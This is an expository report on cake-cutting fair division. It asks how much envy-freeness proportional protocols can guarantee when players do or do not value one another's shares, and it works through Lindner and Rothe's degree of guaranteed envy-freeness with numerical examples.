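# Whether cake-cutting protocols need players to value one another's shares, and what is lost when they do not

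## What a cake-cutting protocol can ask, and what fairness requires it to know

Cake cutting is the mathematical study of dividing one good among several people who value its parts differently. The good can be cut anywhere, and might be a plot of land, a stretch of broadcast time or a birthday cake. Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster started the subject in Poland in the 1940s, and mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have worked on it since.

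A cake-cutting protocol is a procedure that asks the people involved (the players) what they value and uses the answers to decide who gets what. *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting* (Brânzei and Nisan, 2017) describes a centre that starts with no information about the players' tastes and asks questions until it has learned enough to find a fair division. How much it must learn depends on the definition of fairness. Under one common definition, each player's share must reach a fixed standard by her own valuation. Under another, she must also not prefer anybody else's share. The two definitions are equivalent for two players, but with three or more, a division can meet the first without meeting the second, and the second requires information that the first does not.

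### A small cake and two kinds of question

By convention the cake is the interval from 0 to 1. A piece is any part of it, and a share is everything one player holds at the end, which may be several separate pieces. Each player has a measure, meaning her own rule for assigning a value to every piece. Measures obey a few conditions:

- The whole cake is worth 1, and no piece has negative value.
- Values add up: two pieces that do not overlap are together worth the sum of their separate values.
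- From any piece one can cut a part worth any chosen fraction of it, so a single point is worth nothing.

Setting the value of the whole cake at 1 is only a choice of scale, because multiplying all of a player's values by the same positive number changes none of her comparisons. Aziz (2026) does not require it in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*. Aziz also allows a player to find part of the cake worthless, whereas Lindner and Rothe (2009), in *Degrees of Guaranteed Envy-Freeness in Finite Bounded Cake-Cutting Protocols*, require every nonempty piece to have positive value to every player.

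Take a cake whose left third is chocolate, middle third cherry and right third plain, and three players with these measures:

| Player | Chocolate (0 to 1/3) | Cherry (1/3 to 2/3) | Plain (2/3 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Ben | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Cleo | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose the value is spread evenly within each third. Then the left half of the cake (all the chocolate and half the cherry) is worth 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 to Ada, 1/3 to Ben and 1/2 to Cleo.

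A protocol has no access to this table and can only query the players, one at a time. The standard model allows two kinds of query. In a value query, a player is given an interval and reports what it is worth to her. Ada, given the stretch from 1/3 to 1, answers 1/2. In a cut query, a player is given a starting point and a target value, and reports where to cut so that the piece has that value. Ada, given a starting point of 0 and a target of 2/3, answers 1/2. Jack Robertson and William Webb proposed this model in a 1998 book, and Gerhard Woeginger and Jiří Sgall later formalised it and named it the Robertson–Webb model. Mehra and Psomas write in *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting* (2025) that every discrete cake-cutting algorithm they know of fits it. Discrete algorithms exclude procedures in which a referee slides a knife along the cake until somebody shouts. A protocol's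 complexity is usually measured by the number of queries it makes.

The exact query rules vary by author. In Brânzei and Nisan's version, both kinds of query measure from the left end of the cake, so finding the value of an interval in the middle takes two queries and a subtraction. Their value queries may refer only to points where someone has already cut. Aziz lets a cut query start anywhere, but shows that the 2026 protocol keeps its query bound when every queried interval begins and ends at 0, 1 or an earlier cut.

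### Cut-and-choose

The oldest protocol is for two players. One cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, and the other takes the piece he prefers. Acharya and de Raaij (2026), in *Cake Cutting*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, write it out in two queries. With Ada as cutter and Ben as chooser they run as follows:

1. Ask Ada where to cut, starting from 0, to reach the value 1/2. She answers 1/3, the right edge of the chocolate.
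2. Ask Ben what the interval from 0 to 1/3 is worth. He answers 1/6.

Ben's answer, 1/6, is less than 1/2, so he gets the other piece, the cherry and the plain, and Ada gets the chocolate. If he had answered 1/2 or more, he would have received the chocolate. Ada's share is worth 1/2 to her, and Ben's is worth 5/6 to him. Neither envies the other, because Ada values the two pieces equally and Ben has the piece he values more.

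The procedure requires only that Ada cut the cake in two and that Ben choose a piece. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, points out that it is only advice that she should cut evenly and he should take his favourite. Rothe, in *Cake-cutting Algorithms*, likewise separates rules from strategies. A referee can see whether Ada has cut the cake in two, but can't check whether the halves are equal to her, since her measure is private. The guarantee therefore applies to any player who follows the advice, whatever the other player does. If Ben takes the chocolate against his own preference, for example, Ada is left with the cherry and the plain, which are also worth 1/2 to her.

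### Having an opinion, being asked for it, and knowing someone else's

Ada's measure covers the whole cake, so she values Ben's share at 1/2 as soon as he gets it, even if nobody asks her about it. Phrases like "the players value one another's shares" can wrongly suggest that players do this only when asked. Envy doesn't depend on being asked either, since Ada envies Ben whenever she values his share more than her own.

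A protocol may or may not ask a player how much she values another player's share. This matters because the protocol's guarantee must hold for every set of measures that fits the answers received. An opinion that no answer reveals, directly or by inference, could be anything, so the protocol can neither rely on it nor act on it. Protocols often ask about a piece before anyone owns it. When Ben valued the chocolate, it was still unallocated, and his answer decided where it went. In this report, mutual evaluation means that players value, each by her own measure, pieces that others hold or may receive.

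No protocol in this literature requires Ada to know what Ben likes. In Lindner and Rothe's model, each player knows the value of any piece by her own measure and knows nothing of anyone else's. Such knowledge would still be useful to Ada. Brams, Jones and Klamler (2007) note in *Better Ways to Cut a Cake* that a cutter ignorant of the chooser's preferences gets exactly 50%, while the chooser can generally get more. If Ada knew Ben's measure, she could cut at 0.6 instead of 1/3. Ben would value the right-hand piece at about 0.57 and take it, leaving Ada a piece worth about 0.77 to her. Knowing his tastes would let her claim most of the surplus, but she doesn't need that knowledge to guarantee herself half the cake by her own measure and freedom from envy.

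### Proportional and envy-free

A division among n players is proportional if each values her own share at 1/n or more of the whole cake. It is envy-free if no player values another's share above her own. Steinhaus was working with proportionality in the 1940s, and envy-freeness entered mathematics with a 1958 puzzle book by George Gamow and Marvin Stern.

Proportionality consists of n conditions, one for each player and her own share. Envy-freeness has a condition for every ordered pair of players, since Ada not envying Ben is separate from Ben not envying Ada. That makes n(n−1) conditions, or 6 for three players, 12 for four and 90 for ten. Suppose someone proposes a division in which every share is a single interval. Checking that it is proportional takes n value queries, one to each player. Checking directly that it is envy-free takes n(n−1), because each player has to value all the shares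 but one, and subtraction gives the last.

The same contrast appears in the wider literature on fair division. *The Power of Share-Based Notions in Proving Envy-Based Fairness Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes share-based notions, which compare what a player gets with a threshold, from envy-based notions, which compare it with what the others get. The threshold usually depends only on the number of players and the player's own values. According to *Fair Division via the Cake-Cutting Share* (2024), every earlier threshold of this kind reduces to proportionality when the good is divisible.

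In one respect, envy-freeness requires less information than proportionality. Endriss observes that it needs only ordinal information, so Ada has to say which of two shares she prefers, but not how much she values either. Proportionality requires numerical values, since 1/n is a fraction of the value of the whole cake. Neither test compares Ada's valuations with Ben's.

With two players, proportionality and envy-freeness are equivalent, provided the whole cake is allocated. If Ada's share is worth s to her, then Ben's is worth 1 − s to her, because values are additive and the whole cake is worth 1. She is free of envy exactly when s ≥ 1 − s, which is the same as s ≥ 1/2. The same argument applies to Ben. Asking Ada to value her own share therefore also reveals how she values Ben's, which is why two queries were enough for cut-and-choose to deliver both kinds of fairness.

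The proof depends on additivity, and Endriss leaves the case without it as an exercise. If two players each value either half of a good at only 0.3 and the whole at 1, as with a torn banknote, then giving each player half creates no envy, but neither has a proportional share. A player might also value her own piece at 0.6 and the other at 0.8, with the whole still worth 1, because the pieces serve some of the same purposes. She then has more than half the value of the whole but still envies the other player.

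With three or more players, an envy-free division of the whole cake is still proportional, but a proportional division may not be envy-free. If Ada's share in an envy-free division is worth s to her, then none of the n shares is worth more than s to her. Together they are worth 1 to her, so n × s ≥ 1 and s ≥ 1/n. The same holds for every player, so the division is proportional.

The proof applies only to complete divisions, in which no cake is left over. As Brânzei and Nisan remark, throwing the whole cake away is also envy-free, because nobody has anything to envy. Mehra and Psomas restrict their comparison of fairness notions to complete divisions for this reason. Protocols often pass through incomplete stages, where envy-freeness is easy to achieve.

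A proportional division need not be envy-free. If Ada gets the cherry third, Ben the plain third and Cleo the chocolate third, they value their own shares at 1/3, 1/2 and 1/3, so the division is proportional. But Ada values Cleo's share at 1/2, so she envies Cleo.

Suppose a protocol had asked only for those three numbers. From Ada's answer of 1/3, it could work out that the other two shares are together worth 2/3 to her, but not how that 2/3 splits between them. If Ada had Cleo's even-handed measure, she would give the same answer and envy nobody, so the protocol cannot determine from the three numbers whether she envies anyone. Ben values his own share at 1/2, so the other two are worth 1/2 to him combined, and he cannot envy either of them however that half splits. A protocol cannot count on this for every player, because if all three have the same measure, the values of their shares sum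 to 1 and cannot all be 1/2.

Ada's envy is mild compared with what a proportional division can allow. Acharya and de Raaij give an example in which the players are arranged in a circle, and each values her own share at exactly 1/n and the next player's at (n−1)/n. The division is proportional, but each player thinks the next has twice as much as she does when there are three players, and nine times as much when there are ten.

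### The question of 2009

Steinhaus had proved by 1949 that an envy-free division exists for any number of players. Finding one by asking questions turned out to be much harder. Around 1960 John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a protocol for three players. In 1995 Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published one for any number, which always finishes, but with awkward enough measures it can take as long as one likes. What everyone wanted was a bounded protocol, meaning one for which the number of players alone sets a limit on the number of queries. In 2009 nobody had a bounded envy-free protocol for four players, let alone for n. (Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found the first one for any number in 2016, with an astronomical bound, and Aziz's protocol of November 2026 brought the number of queries down to a polynomial in n.)

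Bounded proportional protocols, by contrast, were plentiful. Lindner and Rothe proposed keeping the protocol bounded and proportional and counting how many of the n(n−1) comparisons are guaranteed to be free of envy even when the players' measures are as unfavourable as possible. They called this number the degree of guaranteed envy-freeness. It varied considerably among the existing protocols they examined, although all were proportional. Nobody had designed those protocols to maximize it. Lindner and Rothe emphasized whether a protocol's rules make players evaluate portions other than their own. Their work raises the questions of how much envy-freeness a protocol can guarantee and whether that depends on which players must value which portions.

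## What can be guaranteed when each player values only her own share

### Counting envy-free relations

Lindner and Rothe count envy-free relations, which are ordered pairs of players. The pair (Ada, Ben) is an envy-free relation if, once the division is finished, Ada doesn't value Ben's share above her own. In symbols, the pair (i, j) is an envy-free relation when vᵢ(Cᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Cⱼ), where vᵢ is player i's measure and Cⱼ is player j's share.

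The absence of envy is not transitive. Ada may envy Cleo even if Ada does not envy Ben and Ben does not envy Cleo, because Ben's opinion of Cleo's share is no evidence of Ada's. Two players can also envy each other. A protocol that lacks one of Ada's comparisons can therefore sometimes work it out by subtraction from her other answers, but never from another player's answers.

The degree of guaranteed envy-freeness (DGEF) of a protocol, for a given number of players, is the smallest number of envy-free relations that can result when everybody follows its rules and advice. A particular division may have more, because the players happen to like different things, but the DGEF is the minimum over every possible combination of measures. It is only a total and doesn't identify which relations are always envy-free. A protocol for three players can have a DGEF of 3 even though each of the six relations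 fails for some measures, as long as no more than three ever fail together.

According to Lindner and Rothe, the economists Feldman and Kirman had already counted envious pairs in 1974, but only in existing divisions, which they aimed to improve by trade. Lindner and Rothe applied the count to procedures. Aziz and Mackenzie have since found a bounded envy-free protocol, so a partial guarantee is no longer the only option, but the count is still useful for comparing what different kinds of question can achieve.

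### At least n relations, at most n(n−1)

Lindner and Rothe prove that the DGEF of a proportional protocol for n players lies between n and n(n−1). The upper limit is the number of ordered pairs of players, and a protocol reaches it exactly when it is envy-free.

For the lower limit, suppose Ada's share is worth at least 1/n to her and she envies all n−1 of the others. Then each of their shares is worth more than 1/n to her, so all n shares together are worth more than 1. This is impossible, since the whole cake is worth 1. So there is at least one player she does not envy. The same is true of every player, so there are at least n no-envy relations. With two players, both limits are 2, and with four players, they are 4 and 12.

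A slight extension of this argument limits how many others a player can envy, given what her own share is worth to her. If her share is worth s to her and she envies k others, then she values those k+1 shares at more than (k+1)s in total. The whole cake is worth 1, so (k+1)s must be less than 1, which means k is less than 1/s − 1. Among four players, someone whose share is worth 1/4 to her can envy at most two others, someone with 1/3 can envy at most one, and someone with 1/2 can envy nobody. But n players with identical measures cannot all have more than 1/n, so a protocol that guarantees only own-share values can promise at most that no player envies all the others.

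### Why the count needs proportional protocols

Without proportionality, s can be 0, and the argument guarantees nothing. Consider a protocol that cuts the cake into n strips and hands them out in a fixed order without asking the players anything. Each player may find her own strip the least valuable, in which case there are no envy-free relations. Lindner and Rothe call a protocol with a DGEF of zero completely unfair. Their definition applies to any protocol, but they concentrate on proportional ones because their DGEF is never zero.

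A division can also have many envy-free relations and still be unfair. Suppose a protocol gives Ada the entire cake. She envies nobody, and the other n−1 players envy her but not one another, because they all have nothing. That leaves (n−1)² envy-free relations, or 9 out of 12 with four players and 81 out of 90 with ten. Lindner and Rothe's model excludes this division because it requires every player to receive a nonempty piece. Even so, a high count is weak evidence of fairness unless another condition guarantees each player a minimum share, as proportionality does.

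### The lemma, and its worst case for four players

The central result about protocols without mutual evaluation is Lindner and Rothe's Lemma 3.4. If the rules of a proportional protocol require no player to value another's share, its degree of guaranteed envy-freeness (DGEF) is exactly n, the number of players, so each player is guaranteed only one envy-free relation.

Half of the proof is already done, since proportionality ensures n relations. The other half has to produce measures for which only n hold. For n ≥ 3, Lindner and Rothe give every player the following values for the finished shares:

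- n/n², which equals 1/n, for her own share
- 2/n² for one other share
- (n+1)/n² for each of the remaining n−2 shares

These add up to 1, because n + 2 + (n−2)(n+1) = n². Each player values her own share at exactly 1/n, so the division is proportional, but she values each of n−2 other shares at 1/n² more than her own.

With four players the values are sixteenths. In this table each row shows how one player values all four shares, and Dan is the fourth player:

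| | Ada's share | Ben's share | Cleo's share | Dan's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4/16 | 2/16 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Ben | 5/16 | 4/16 | 2/16 | 5/16 |
| Cleo | 5/16 | 5/16 | 4/16 | 2/16 |
| Dan | 2/16 | 5/16 | 5/16 | 4/16 |

If players report only the values of their own shares, their answers give just the diagonal of the table, four values of 4/16. In this table, each player envies two others, so 4 of the 12 relations are envy-free. If all sixteen entries were 4/16, the players would give the same four answers, but there would be no envy. The answers are identical in both cases, so the guarantee has to cover the worse one.

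### Lone Chooser

The lemma is easier to believe with a real protocol to try it on. A. M. Fink published one in 1964, now usually called Lone Chooser, in which players join one at a time. For three players it goes like this:

1. Ada and Ben divide the cake by cut-and-choose.
2. Ada cuts her half into three slices that she values equally, and Ben does the same with his.
3. Cleo takes the slice she likes best from Ada's plate and the slice she likes best from Ben's. Ada and Ben keep the rest.

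The result is proportional. Ada had at least 1/2 and keeps two thirds of it, which is at least 1/3, and so does Ben. Cleo takes the best of three slices from each plate, so by her own measure she gets at least a third of each plate's value, and therefore at least 1/3 of the whole cake. A fourth player could join in the same way if the first three each cut their shares into four. Nobody needs to know in advance how many players there will be, but after a few arrivals each share consists of many small pieces.

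To find the worst case, give the three players new measures. Ada and Ben each value both of the original halves at 1/2. Cleo happens to take a slice from Ben's plate that is worth nothing to Ada, and a slice from Ada's plate that is worth nothing to Ben. Cleo herself cares only about Ada's half, and values its three slices at 1/3 each. The finished shares then have these values:

| | Ada's share | Ben's share | Cleo's share |
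|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Cleo | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Take Ada's row. She keeps two slices worth 1/6 each. Cleo has the third, also worth 1/6 to Ada, plus a slice of Ben's that adds nothing. Ben gave up only what Ada considers worthless, so the part he keeps is still worth the full 1/2 to her. Each player holds exactly 1/3 and envies one other, and three of the six relations are envy-free, the minimum for a proportional protocol. (Lindner and Rothe require every piece to have some positive value, but a tiny value in place of each zero changes none of the comparisons.)

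Here too, no player is guaranteed not to envy a particular other player. If all the value Ada saw in Ben's half had been in the slice Cleo took from it, she would value Cleo's share at 2/3 and Ben's at nothing, so she would envy Cleo instead of Ben.

The same thing can happen with more players. Suppose that three players, Ada, Ben and Cleo, have already been served, and each values all three shares at 1/3. Dan joins and takes one slice in four from each plate, and each slice he takes is worthless to the two earlier players who did not cut it. Ada is left with 1/4. She values Ben's and Cleo's shares at 1/3 each and Dan's at 1/12, so she envies two people, and Ben and Cleo are in the same position. Suppose also that Dan values Cleo's plate at zero and the other two at 1/2 each, spread evenly over their slices. He then gets 1/4 and values what Ada and Ben keep at 3/8 each, so he envies them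 but not Cleo. Four of the twelve relations are therefore envy-free. The construction works for any larger number of players if everyone before the last arrival agrees about the value of all the shares.

### What the lemma's condition has to mean

Nobody in Lone Chooser values another player's share, even though Cleo inspects every slice on Ada's plate before choosing one. Cleo compares single slices, while Ada's final share is two slices together. Cleo's choice shows that she likes one slice at least as well as each of the others, but not how she ranks Ada's pair against her own two slices from different plates. If Cleo had to report numbers for all six slices, adding them up could reveal that Ada's share is worth 2/3 to her. The division would still be the same, because a valuation helps to prevent envy only if the protocol can still act on it, and Lone Chooser has no further step that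 uses the information.

The worst-case measures must also fit every answer the players have already given. The lemma's proof assigns values to the finished shares as if no earlier answer restricted them, but earlier answers sometimes do. In Lone Chooser, for instance, Ada's first cut fixes her value for Ben's original half at 1/2, and her later cuts fix her value for the slice that Cleo took from her at 1/6. The lemma's values for three players (3/9 for the player's own share, 2/9 and 4/9 for the others) are still compatible with these answers. If Ada values the slice that Cleo took from Ben at 1/18, then Cleo's share is worth 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9 to Ada, and Ben's is worth 1/2 − 1/18 = 4/9.

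Some protocols rule out valuations in which each player values her own share at exactly 1/n and prefers n−2 of the other shares. Suppose Ada cuts the whole cake into n pieces that she values equally, and each player gets one. Ada can't envy anybody, although no rule told her to value the other players' shares. In Rothe's distinction between rules and strategies, the rule is only to cut n pieces, and making them equal is strategic advice. By following that advice, Ada fixes in advance what everyone's share is worth to her. So the condition "the rules require no valuation of other shares" is too loose if read literally. The proof works only if the players' answers leave such valuations possible for all of them at once.

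In Steinhaus's protocol Cut Your Own Piece, every player marks the cake into n adjacent pieces, each worth 1/n to her, without regard to anyone else's marks. Each player then receives at least one of the pieces she marked, possibly with some leftover cake. Steinhaus stated in the 1969 edition of *Mathematical Snapshots* that a suitable choice of pieces always exists, but gave no rule for finding one. Lindner and Rothe put the DGEF of this version at n, reasoning that no player evaluates another's marks.

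That figure is right if the leftovers can go to anyone. Suppose three players, Ada, Ben and Cleo, receive pieces in that order from left to right. Ben's piece is the middle third by his own valuation, so he values everything to its left at 1/3 and everything to its right at 1/3. If Ada gets everything to the left, plus a leftover strip between Ben's piece and Cleo's that Ben values at 1/9, then Ben values Ada's share at 4/9 and Cleo's at 2/9, so he envies Ada. Ada and Cleo can both envy Ben if each values her own share at about 1/3 and his at 1/2. Three relations then hold, as the lemma says.

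But if every share must be a single interval, the strip cannot cross over to Ada. Each side of Ben's share is then worth at most 1/3 to him, so he envies nobody. With n players, if the kth player from the left holds her own kth piece, the k−1 players to her left divide a stretch worth at most (k−1)/n to her. At least one of them therefore has a share worth 1/n or less to her, and the same is true on her right. (If she holds a different one of her pieces, one side alone contains two players she does not envy.) So each of the n−2 players in the middle has at least two envy-free relations and each of the two at the ends has at least one, for a total of at least 2n−2. The players answered the same questions as before, all about pieces they might receive themselves, but requiring single intervals makes their answers informative about other people's shares.

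### Everyone inspects the cake, and the guarantee is still n

A protocol can require players to compare several pieces and still guarantee them no more than the minimum. In *A new proportional procedure for the n−person cake−cutting problem*, Tasnádi (2003) proposed a procedure in which one of three players, say Ada, cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally. Ben and Cleo each mark the two pieces they like best. If they mark the same two, they share each of those by cut-and-choose, and Ada takes the third. Otherwise exactly one piece has both their marks, and they share that one by cut-and-choose. Ben and Ada then share the piece that only he marked, and Cleo and Ada share the piece that only Cleo marked, in the same way.

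Each player gets at least a third of the cake by their own valuation. Ben's two marked pieces are together worth at least 2/3 to him, and he gets at least half of each, so his share is worth at least 1/3 to him. Ada gets either a whole piece or at least half of each of two pieces, and either share is worth at least 1/3 to her.

For more players the procedure is recursive. Ada cuts n pieces, each of the others marks n−1 of them, and n−1 participants divide each piece by the procedure for n−1 players. These smaller divisions have n(n−1) places in total. The others take (n−1)² of them, and Ada fills the remaining n−1, taking more than one place in the same division if necessary. Each place gives her at least 1/(n−1) of a piece worth 1/n to her, so together they give her at least 1/n.

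Lindner and Rothe find a DGEF of only n here as well. The three-player case where Ben and Cleo mark different pairs shows why. Each player helps divide two of the pieces and has no say in how the other two players split the third. If all three players value each original piece at 1/3, Ada gets half of each of two pieces, worth 1/3 in total. Ben and Cleo split the remaining piece, and all its value to Ada may lie in Ben's portion. Ben's share is then worth 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 to her, and Cleo's 1/6. Ben can envy Cleo for the same reason, and Cleo can envy Ada. All three players valued every original piece, and the protocol collected many of those valuations, but the envy comes from later cuts. In Last Diminisher, which has a higher DGEF, the players still in the game judge the exact piece that somebody is about to take.

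### How large the envy can be

Lindner and Rothe consider a protocol fairer if it has a higher DGEF. An obvious objection is that this count gives a slight preference the same weight as a very strong one.

Envy can be enormous even when a division is proportional. In the circle of players described earlier, each player values her own share at 1/n and the next player's at (n−1)/n. Lone Chooser can produce envy of this size too. If the last player to join values only one plate, and values its n slices equally, then in her view she gets 1/n of the cake and the plate's owner keeps (n−1)/n.

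The more people a player envies, the lower the limit on how much she can envy any one of them. Suppose she values her own share at 1/n or more and envies k others. Each of those k shares is worth more than 1/n to her, so her own share and k−1 of the envied ones total at least k/n, which leaves at most (n−k)/n for the largest. That limit is (n−1)/n if she envies one person and falls to 2/n if she envies n−2, the most she can.

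In the lemma's worst case for ten players, each player values her own share at 10/100, one other share at 2/100 and the remaining eight at 11/100. Only 10 of the 90 relations are envy-free, although each player thinks the shares she envies are just a tenth larger than her own. In the circle, which is also proportional, each player values her own share at 1/10 and the next player's at 9/10. Each envies one person, so 80 of the 90 relations are envy-free. Most people would surely rather be in the first division, yet the second ranks far higher by the number of envy-free relations. A DGEF describes a protocol rather than a single division, but the difficulty remains, because a DGEF of 80 would not by itself rule out the circle.

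*Approximate Envy-Freeness in Graphical Cake Cutting* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) measures envy both additively (how much more another's share is worth than one's own) and multiplicatively (how many times as much). Under proportionality alone, the worst values for n players are (n−2)/n and n−1, or 0.8 and 9 for ten players. The paper's cake is a network, such as a system of roads, and each share must be connected, so an envy-free division may not exist. But the paper proves that some division always keeps additive envy to at most 1/2. Additive envy can exceed 1/2 in a proportional division of an ordinary cake among five or more players.

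The total also doesn't show how the envy is distributed. If 10 of 12 relations are envy-free, the other two may involve one envious player or two. Lindner and Rothe contrast their "utilitarian" total with the "egalitarian" criterion of Brams, Jones and Klamler, who count how many others the most envious player envies. And the total gives every pair equal weight, including pairs in which one player could never see the other's share.

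The count has the advantage of needing only ordinal information, as envy-freeness itself does. Adding up or comparing amounts of envy requires treating a tenth of the cake's value to Ada as equivalent to a tenth of its value to Ben, an equivalence that comes from the convention of setting the whole cake's value to each player at 1. A protocol that reaches the maximum count, n(n−1), removes all envy. A lower count shows how many comparisons are guaranteed to be free of envy, but not how much envy can arise in the others.

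## How valuing a piece before it is handed over prevents envy

Lone Chooser and Tasnádi's procedure guarantee only the minimum. Lindner and Rothe argue that a protocol does better if the players value a piece before it is handed over. Suppose Cleo is about to receive a piece. If everybody else first says what it is worth to them, their answers show who would envy her while the piece can still be trimmed or given to someone else.

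Envy compares two shares, but when Ada values Cleo's piece before it is handed over, Ada doesn't have her own share yet. She can say that Cleo's piece is worth 0.3 to her, but not whether her own share will be worth as much. Protocols handle this with a threshold. If Ada values Cleo's piece at 1/n or less, and later receives a share she values at 1/n or more, she won't envy Cleo. An early valuation therefore has to be combined with a guaranteed minimum for the player who made it, which proportionality provides.

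### Last Diminisher

Banach and Knaster devised the oldest protocol that works this way, and Steinhaus published it in 1948. For n players it runs as follows:

1. One player cuts a piece that is worth exactly 1/n to her.
2. The piece goes round the other players. Anyone who values it at more than 1/n trims it to exactly 1/n, and anyone else passes it on as it is.
3. The last player to trim the piece takes it and leaves. If nobody trimmed it, the player who cut it takes it.
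4. The trimmings go back into the cake, and the remaining players start again. The last two use cut-and-choose.

Ada, Ben and Cleo are dividing the cake with a chocolate, a cherry and a plain third. Ada likes chocolate best, Ben likes plain best and Cleo values all three equally. Cleo cuts first and offers the chocolate third, which is worth 1/3 to her. Ada values it at 1/2, so she trims it to the stretch from 0 to 2/9, which is worth 1/3 to her. Ben values the trimmed piece at 1/9 and passes, so Ada takes it and leaves. If nobody had asked Ada, Cleo would have taken what Ada considers half the cake, and Ada would have shared the other half with Ben. She could easily have ended up with 1/4, so in this case the trimming protects her proportional share as well.

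Cleo and Ben then divide the rest. Cleo cuts it at 11/18, which gives two pieces of equal value to her, and Ben takes the right-hand one. The finished shares have these values:

| | Ada's share (0 to 2/9) | Cleo's share (2/9 to 11/18) | Ben's share (11/18 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Ben | 1/9 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Cleo | 2/9 | 7/18 | 7/18 |

Five of the six relations are envy-free. The exception is Ada's envy of Cleo, whose share contains the chocolate that Ada trimmed off and most of the cherry. Ada had already left when Cleo and Ben made their shares, so she never valued them. All envy in Last Diminisher arises this way. Players value every piece handed over before they leave but none made afterwards, so they can only envy someone who leaves later.

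Lindner and Rothe put the protocol's DGEF at 2 + n(n−1)/2. In the first round, n−1 players value the piece being handed over at 1/n or less, in the next round n−2 players do, and so on down to 1, for a total of n(n−1)/2. Cut-and-choose ensures that neither of the last two players envies the other, but the total includes only one of those two relations, so the other is added. The second extra relation comes from the first player to leave, who has at least 1/n and so can't envy everybody.

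### Two ways to set the target

The instruction to start again with the remaining players has two possible meanings. With four players, the second piece could be worth 1/4 of the whole cake to its taker, or an equal share (1/3) of what remains. Either rule gives a proportional division.

Suppose that Ada leaves first and Ben second, and that Cleo and Dan finish with cut-and-choose. Under both rules, Ben, Cleo and Dan don't envy Ada (three relations), Cleo and Dan don't envy Ben (two), and Cleo and Dan don't envy each other (two). Ada has 1/4, so she can envy at most two of the others. There is therefore at least one player she doesn't envy, which brings the total number of envy-free relations to at least 8.

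Whether Ben can envy both Cleo and Dan depends on how much he leaves with. Suppose he values Ada's piece at 1/8 of the cake. If he leaves with 1/4 of the whole cake, the rest is worth 5/8 to him, and Cleo and Dan may get 5/16 each, so he can envy both. If he leaves with a third of what remained after Ada, he has a third of 7/8, which is 7/24, and Cleo and Dan have 14/24 between them. They can't both have more than 7/24, so he envies at most one of them.

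| | Target: 1/4 of the whole cake | Target: an equal share of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Most players Ada can envy | 2 | 2 |
| Most players Ben can envy | 2 | 1 |
| Most players Cleo and Dan can envy | 0 | 0 |
| Envy-free relations, out of 12 | 8 | 9 |

So the second rule ensures 9 relations, one more than the published 8. The players answer no extra questions, and Ben gets a larger share. For n players, the rule ensures n(n+1)/2 − 1 relations, n−3 more than the published formula gives, because each player who leaves after the first and before the last two gains one.

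*Divide-and-conquer* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2010) gives a matching count for the moving-knife version of the protocol, which Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier described in 1961. A referee slides a knife from left to right, and a player calls "stop" when they value the stretch since the last cut at an equal share of what remained after that cut. The first player to call may envy n−2 others, the second n−3, and so on, for a total of at most (n−1)(n−2)/2. With four players, that is at most 3 cases of envy, so at least 9 of the 12 relations are envy-free.

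### Splitting the players into groups

In 1984 Shimon Even and Azaria Paz published a protocol, usually called divide-and-conquer, that divides the players into groups as it divides the cake. With four players, three each mark the point where they think the cake splits in half, and the cut is made at the middle mark. The fourth player joins whichever side is worth at least half to him. Suppose Ada marks 0.4, Ben 0.5 and Cleo 0.6. The cut is at 0.5, and Dan, the fourth player, prefers the left side. He shares it with Ada, Ben and Cleo share the right, and each pair uses cut-and-choose.

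Ada considers the left side worth at least half the cake, so she gets at least 1/4 and values the right side at no more than 1/2. If she envied both Ben and Cleo, their shares would together be worth more than 1/2 to her, which is impossible. She therefore envies at most one of them, and cut-and-choose ensures that she doesn't envy Dan. The same reasoning gives every player two envy-free relations, for a total of 8.

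Larger groups keep splitting until everyone is alone. An odd group of 2k+1 splits into k and k+1, with a cut that divides the value in the same ratio. Each split adds one envy-free relation for every player in it, because there is at least one player on the other side whom she doesn't envy. Eight players go through three rounds, which gives 24 relations. Five players all take part in the first two rounds, and two of them need a third, so the total is 5 + 5 + 2 = 12. In general, all n players take part in ⌊log₂ n⌋ rounds, and 2n − 2^(⌊log₂ n⌋+1) of them need one more, so the DGEF is n⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2n − 2^(⌊log₂ n⌋+1).

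This equals the published figure for Last Diminisher at three, four and five players and is lower from six onward (16 against 17 at six). Everyone values the two sides before anyone receives any cake, but the envy comes from later cuts, as in Tasnádi's procedure. Ada knows what the right half is worth to her but has no say in where Ben and Cleo cut it.

### When an early valuation does little

In Lone Divider, every player judges every piece before anyone receives one, and the guarantee is still only 2n−2. Steinhaus found the method for three players, and Harold Kuhn extended it to any number in 1967. With four players, Ada cuts the cake into four pieces that she values equally. Ben, Cleo and Dan each say which pieces they would accept, meaning those they value at 1/4 of the cake or more. If all three can have a different acceptable piece, they take those pieces, Ada takes the one left over,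 and the division is finished.

Ada envies nobody, because she values all four pieces equally. Suppose Ben values his own piece at 4/16 and the other three at 5/16, 5/16 and 2/16. He received one of the three pieces he had called acceptable, but he envies the two people whose pieces he values at 5/16. If Cleo and Dan are in the same position, six of the twelve possible no-envy relations hold, three for Ada and one each for Ben, Cleo and Dan.

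Asking players only whether a piece is acceptable does not rule out envy. If Ben calls a piece acceptable, it is worth at least 1/4 to him, which protects him if he receives it but doesn't show whether he would envy Cleo if she did. If he refuses a piece, it is worth less than 1/4 to him, and he will get at least 1/4 himself, so he won't envy whoever receives it. Each refusal therefore secures one envy-free relation. A player who accepts all four pieces must value each at exactly 1/4, since they add up to 1, so she envies nobody either. A player secures the fewest envy-free relations, only one, by accepting every piece but one.

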